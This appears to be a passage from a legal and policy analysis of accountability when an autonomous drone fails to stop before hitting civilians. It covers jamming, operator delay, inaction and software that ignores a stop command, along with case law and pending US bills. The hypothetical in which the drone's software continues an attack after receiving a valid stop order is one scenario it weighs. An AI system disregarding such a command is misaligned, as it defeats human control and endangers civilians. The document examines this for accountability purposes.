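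Holding the commander responsible for the launch decision works well when the commander could have foreseen the problem, but less well the longer a weapon stays in the air. Suppose civilian convoys cross the search box at random, once a week on average. The truck-hunting drone can search for up to 38 minutes, so there is about a 0.4 percent chance that one arrives in that time. For a drone that could search for nine hours, the chance would be about 5 percent, which a commander who accepted the smaller risk might not accept.

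It is also unclear whether a search followed by several dives counts as one attack or several. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits each dive at a vehicle better than the search before it. If every dive is a separate attack, each needs its own judgment, which nobody can make while the link is down. The commander's judgment at launch can substitute only if the limits on time, area and target are tight enough to keep that judgment valid for every dive.

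The launch decision also can't excuse people who learn of the mistake later and still have a way to stop the drone.

### Four ways a stop can fail

Suppose the drone hits a bus and kills 20 people. The stop command may have failed in one of four ways:

- **Jammed:** the operator sent it in time, but the drone never received it.
- **Late:** the operator sent it after the drone could no longer turn away.
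- **Never sent:** the operator had a working link and did nothing.
- **Ignored:** the drone received the command in time, but its software continued the attack.

The table shows whether each person or body would likely be legally responsible. It assumes that nobody wanted to hit a bus.

| Who | Jammed | Late | Never sent | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | No | Only if the delay was careless | Yes, if they saw the buses or should have | No |
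| Launching commander | If they expected both jamming and civilian traffic and took no precautions | If they knowingly gave the operator too many drones | If they knew the operator was not watching | If they knew about the fault |
| Area commander | If they knew and could have had the drone shot down | If they held up a warning | If they knew and had authority over the drone unit | As for jamming |
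| Officials who approved fielding | Very unlikely in court | Very unlikely in court | No | Very unlikely in court, even if they skipped a required check |
| Software supplier | Probably not, if the radio met the Army's specification | Only if a faulty display caused the delay | No, unless the display hid the buses | Possibly, but a court may dismiss the claim |
| State | If its forces failed to take feasible precautions | The same | Probably | Disputed if nobody was at fault |

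### The operator

For most war crimes involving attacks on civilians, prosecutors have to prove intent or knowledge, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. An operator who sent the command to stop in time had neither intent nor knowledge, so the operator is easy to clear if the command was jammed or the system did not act on it. The operator still has to warn others.

American military law also has a lesser offence, dereliction of duty, for which neglect is enough. Prosecutors must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it. This offence fits an operator who had a clear view of the buses and sent no command. If the operator recognised a bus and deliberately let the drone hit it, the failure to act could itself be a war crime. Article 86 of the protocol requires states to act against serious violations that result from failing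 to perform a duty to act.

Responsibility is hardest to judge when the operator acts too late to stop the system. An operator who was still handling another drone's alert was probably not negligent, but one who was looking at a phone probably was.

An American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, is a precedent for failing to stop an attack in time. On 3 October 2015 the crew of an AC-130 gunship mistook the hospital, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, for a building held by the Taliban. The attack killed 42 people. According to General John Campbell, then commander of US forces in Afghanistan, the charity phoned an American officer 12 minutes after the firing began. Headquarters took another 17 minutes to realise the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

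The military disciplined 16 people, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. It reasoned that the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. A crew that hit a bus because of a slow stop order would probably face similar consequences.

### The commanders

In its strict legal sense, command responsibility makes superiors answer for crimes by people under their effective control. The superior must have known about the crimes, or had reason to know, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions set out the underlying duties. People often use the term more loosely, as if it also covered a drone's mistakes.

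A drone cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine of command responsibility applies only when a human subordinate commits one. If the operator did everything right and a jammer blocked the command to stop, no subordinate committed a crime that the commander could have prevented. The commander can still be held responsible for their own choices, such as launching the drone without adequate limits, just as they can when using artillery or any other weapon.

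The usual test for those choices is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic on the charge arising from his devastation of northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him, but the tribunal found that his judgment was honest and based on what he knew. By the same reasoning, a commander who had checked the roads before launching would not be guilty just because buses appeared.

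Jamming, however, is usually foreseeable. Jajcay's team lost 31 percent of its flights to enemy jamming, and in the earlier example an operator with ten drones decided too late on 18 percent of alerts. If those two problems are independent, a stop command would work only about 57 percent of the time (0.69 × 0.82). A commander who launched near a busy road and relied on that command to protect civilians would have a weak defence.

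The standard for decisions made with AI is unsettled. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI has recommended. It argues that the reasonable-commander test still applies, but that published Australian doctrine has not explained how to meet it in those conditions. The author had to improvise a procedure, and an operator with 20 seconds to stop a drone has even less time to do that.

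The area commander, who is in charge of all the forces around the search box, may have no authority over the drone unit and, in a coalition, may belong to another country. Without that authority, the commander would not bear command responsibility for the operator's conduct. But the commander may be the only person able to order a fighter or an air-defence battery to shoot the drone down. If a warning about the buses reaches the area headquarters and an officer there fails to pass it on, that officer may be guilty of dereliction of duty. If the warning arrives after the impact, nobody at the headquarters could have used it to prevent the impact.

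### The officials who approved the drone

The officials who approve a weapon for fielding do not control the forces that use it, so command responsibility does not apply to them. To convict them of a crime, prosecutors would need to prove something extreme, such as that the officials knew a drone would attack buses and approved it anyway.

Civil suits are also difficult. A federal employee acting within the scope of the job generally cannot be sued personally for negligence, so the claim goes against the government instead. The government can then rely on an exception to its liability for decisions that involve policy judgment, such as how much jamming resistance is enough.

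That exception does not protect officials who break a specific, mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a family to sue over a polio vaccine that officials had allegedly licensed without receiving the required safety data. The Pentagon's directive similarly requires reviewers to verify that operators have clear deactivation procedures. If reviewers skipped this check and the drone later failed to respond to a stop command, the exception might not apply.

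The family would probably still lose, because another exception bars claims arising from combatant activities in time of war. The realistic consequences for these officials are an inspector general's report, a damaging hearing in Congress or the loss of a job.

### The software supplier

A supplier can use the government-contractor defence to ask a court to dismiss a negligence claim. The Supreme Court set out its conditions in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of.

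This defence fits the jammed drone well if the Army specified a radio that could withstand a certain level of jamming and the supplier delivered it. It fails if the supplier knew of a cheap way to block the radio and did not tell the Army. The reporting duties in Senator Gillibrand's S. 4656 could make this easier to prove.

The supplier's defence is weakest when the drone ignores a command. If the specification required the drone to break off when ordered and the software did not do so, the drone did not meet the specification. A vague specification, such as "The drone shall respond appropriately to operator commands", would also weaken the defence because it leaves most of the design to the supplier.

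Victims may be unable to recover damages in court. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives of some of the passengers sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. A court might treat a supplier differently if the supplier had departed from the military's instructions. The military could also pursue the supplier for breach of contract, but any money would go to the military, not the victims.

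### The state

A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, including acts that break their orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions adds a duty to pay compensation for violations. Because no one individual has to be found guilty, the state is the most promising party to hold responsible when a mistake has many small causes.

A state is responsible only if it has violated the law. If the commander checked the roads, set tight limits and used a well-tested drone, and an unforeseeable jammer blocked the stop command, the state may have broken no rule. Lawyers disagree about a drone that hits a civilian bus because a hidden fault made it ignore the command. Some say the state attacked the bus and not knowing about the fault is no excuse. Others say the strike was an accident, as when a bomb's guidance fails. The second view is closer to how states have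 usually treated malfunctioning weapons.

States sometimes pay compensation without accepting that they broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Flight 655, but did not admit liability. The families had waited eight years, and the payment depended on a settlement between the American and Iranian governments.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

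The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee, so in his view neither is responsible for the result.

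In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills: the programmers, the commanders or the machine. He argued that programmers are not to blame if they warned that the machine might make its own choices, that commanders cannot fairly be held responsible for choices they did not control, and that the machine cannot be meaningfully punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

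The argument is weaker for the truck-hunting drone than for the machines Matthias had in mind. If the drone's software does not change after testing, testers can estimate how often it attacks the wrong vehicle. A commander who launches it accepts a measurable risk, as with artillery shells that sometimes land off target. And if a jammer blocked the stop command, the failure has little to do with autonomy, because the same jammer could block the abort signal to a remotely guided missile.

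Sparrow's argument is strongest when the drone ignores a valid command for a reason that good-faith testing did not find. The operator, the commander and the engineers may all have acted reasonably, even though 20 people died. Philosophers who share Sparrow's premise about responsibility will see this as a reason not to use the weapon. Others will reply, correctly, that people already accept accidents that are nobody's fault when they involve ordinary weapons. But a force that buys machines nobody fully understands is choosing to have more such accidents.

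*Out of the Loop* (2013), by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers with military backgrounds, argues that a person can still answer for an autonomous weapon because a person decides to program and use it. This argument works when somebody made a bad decision, such as giving one operator 40 drones or launching after a safety message about the faulty software. It does not help when every decision was reasonable, or when the mistake resulted from ten small errors, none bad enough to punish.

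Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed a different remedy in *War Torts* (2016). She accepted that an autonomous weapon could cause a serious violation of the laws of war without anyone having the intent that a war crime requires. She argued that states should pay for such violations, much as a company may have to pay for an accident even if no one committed a crime. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to harm from lawful attacks.

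If a strike goes ahead because the stop command was jammed, it may not violate the law as long as reasonable precautions were taken, so the 2016 version might not compensate the bus passengers' families, while the later version would.

Liability could also make states build better ways to stop their weapons. Suppose 5,000 drones make five wrong attacks, as in the earlier example of a fault that appears once in 1,000 flights. If each attack kills 20 people and the state pays $250,000 per victim, the total is $25 million, or $5,000 per drone. Even a government that cared only about money would have reason to spend up to $2,500 per drone on a separate command channel that prevented half of these attacks.

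Crootof's proposal that states pay compensation is the best of these answers for the victims. It would not identify the officer who should have acted, and a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense. The states that use these weapons most would also have to agree to it, and the United States and Russia have so far resisted any binding rules. But a state could pay the families whether or not a court-martial convicts anyone.

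### The designated commander

Senator Schiff's bill, S. 4697, would require the defence secretary to ensure in advance that a "designated commander" is accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed to the choice of target. The bill defines this person as the "highest ranking commissioned officer within the chain of command" with operational or administrative command over the weapon.

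The definition prevents the military from putting all the blame on a young operator, but it could cover very senior officers. Taken literally, it could make the combatant commander the designated commander of the truck-hunting drone, even though that officer may not know the drone is in the air. The phrase "operational or administrative" could also refer to two different officers. The president and the defence secretary are civilians, so neither could be the designated commander.

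The bill does not define "engagement". The term can naturally be read to cover the period from the choice of a target to the impact, which would make the designated commander accountable for failing to stop the drone as well as for deciding to attack. The commander must also exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". But the bill does not specifically require this officer or anyone else to order a stop when a mistake becomes apparent.

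A court-martial would still need proof of an offence to convict the commander designated as accountable under the bill. A commander who had taken every precaution could be acquitted if a jammer blocked the stop command. The bill's main benefit is that investigators would know whose decisions to examine first. It would be more useful if it also named the person who must order a stop in the seconds available, normally the operator or the mission commander.

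The bill creates a strong incentive to designate a commander for each weapon. Once it took effect, the secretary would have to review the weapons already in use and immediately stop using any that the secretary could not confirm as compliant. A weapon with no designated commander would presumably fail that review.

The Coons-Reed bill, which the Senate committee's defence bill largely follows, would keep personnel "responsible for the development, deployment, and use" of autonomous weapons, but it does not specify which personnel. It addresses failure to stop a system only indirectly, by requiring that operators retain a means of deactivating systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior".

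The Coons-Reed bill would also exempt some weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The exemption would apply only if the defence secretary found the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notified Congress, and no defence committee objected within 30 days. The clause on responsible personnel would then not apply to these weapons, which are especially hard to stop. It is unclear whether the committee kept this exemption.

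### Records and reports of failures

Investigators cannot assign responsibility without knowing which of the four failures happened. Senator Kelly's bill, S. 4682, would require weapons, "to the maximum extent practicable", to record target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. Schiff's bill has a similar rule without that qualifier and would also require a record of who the designated commander was. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text also requires records of target selection data and logic, as well as methods for intervention or termination.

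These records would mainly show why the drone attacked. A stop command should count as an operator's action, so a log would probably show whether and when the operator sent it. None of the bills specifically requires a record of when the drone received the command or what it did next.

The times of the command, its receipt and the attack would distinguish most of the cases. A command sent in time with no receipt suggests jamming, while a receipt followed by an attack suggests a software fault. A missing receipt does not prove jamming, however, and the drone would have to transmit its own record before impact.

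*The Cove* suggests a related record for strikes that an AI recommends, listing the model's name and stated confidence, the evidence people used to check the target, and any doubts about the training data. The article draws partly on the dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system linked to target lists in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers described very brief human checks, and the Israeli military rejected that account. Detailed records could have helped an independent reviewer settle the dispute. But *The Cove*'s list, like the bills, mainly covers the decision to attack.

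Kelly's bill would also create a central repository of incidents, and the committee's text includes one for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Under Kelly's bill, units would have to report malfunctions that affect the use of force, failures "affecting command or operator control", and cases in which a weapon selected the wrong target but did not attack it. A drone that ignored a stop command clearly belongs in the repository, but one that an enemy jammed might not, because arguably nothing malfunctioned.

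The repository is better for finding faults than for assigning blame. Kelly's bill would model it on aviation safety reporting, which works partly because pilots can report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment. If prosecutors could search the repository for culprits, operators would report less. The military could run one investigation for safety and a separate one for discipline, as it often does after aircraft accidents.

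Incident reporting may have a better chance of becoming law than the proposal for a designated commander. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL* includes a section on an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme. The section is among the cyberspace provisions, so it may deal more with software flaws than with incidents such as a drone hitting a bus. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate had only its committee's version.

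### Senator Gallego's questions

President Trump's June memorandum ordered a quick revision of the Pentagon's directive and called for "rigorous oversight", but Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memorandum does not specify who would conduct that oversight. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, sent Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the revision and asked for answers by 26 June.

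Gallego asked how the 2023 directive would prevent friendly fire and what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked about enemies who might cause an accident to get American troops expelled from a host country, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. His letter says the directive ensures that weapons "allow for termination", but he did not ask who must order a stop or who is accountable if the stop fails.

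Gallego's last question comes closest to the issue of who answers when a system is not stopped. He asked which staff were responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm from these weapons, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation working on them, had any such staff of its own. An answer could identify who would investigate the bus strike, but those people might have no power to discipline anyone. Kelly's bill would create a Pentagon office to coordinate such investigations. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* covered the letter before the deadline, and no reply from Hegseth has become public since.
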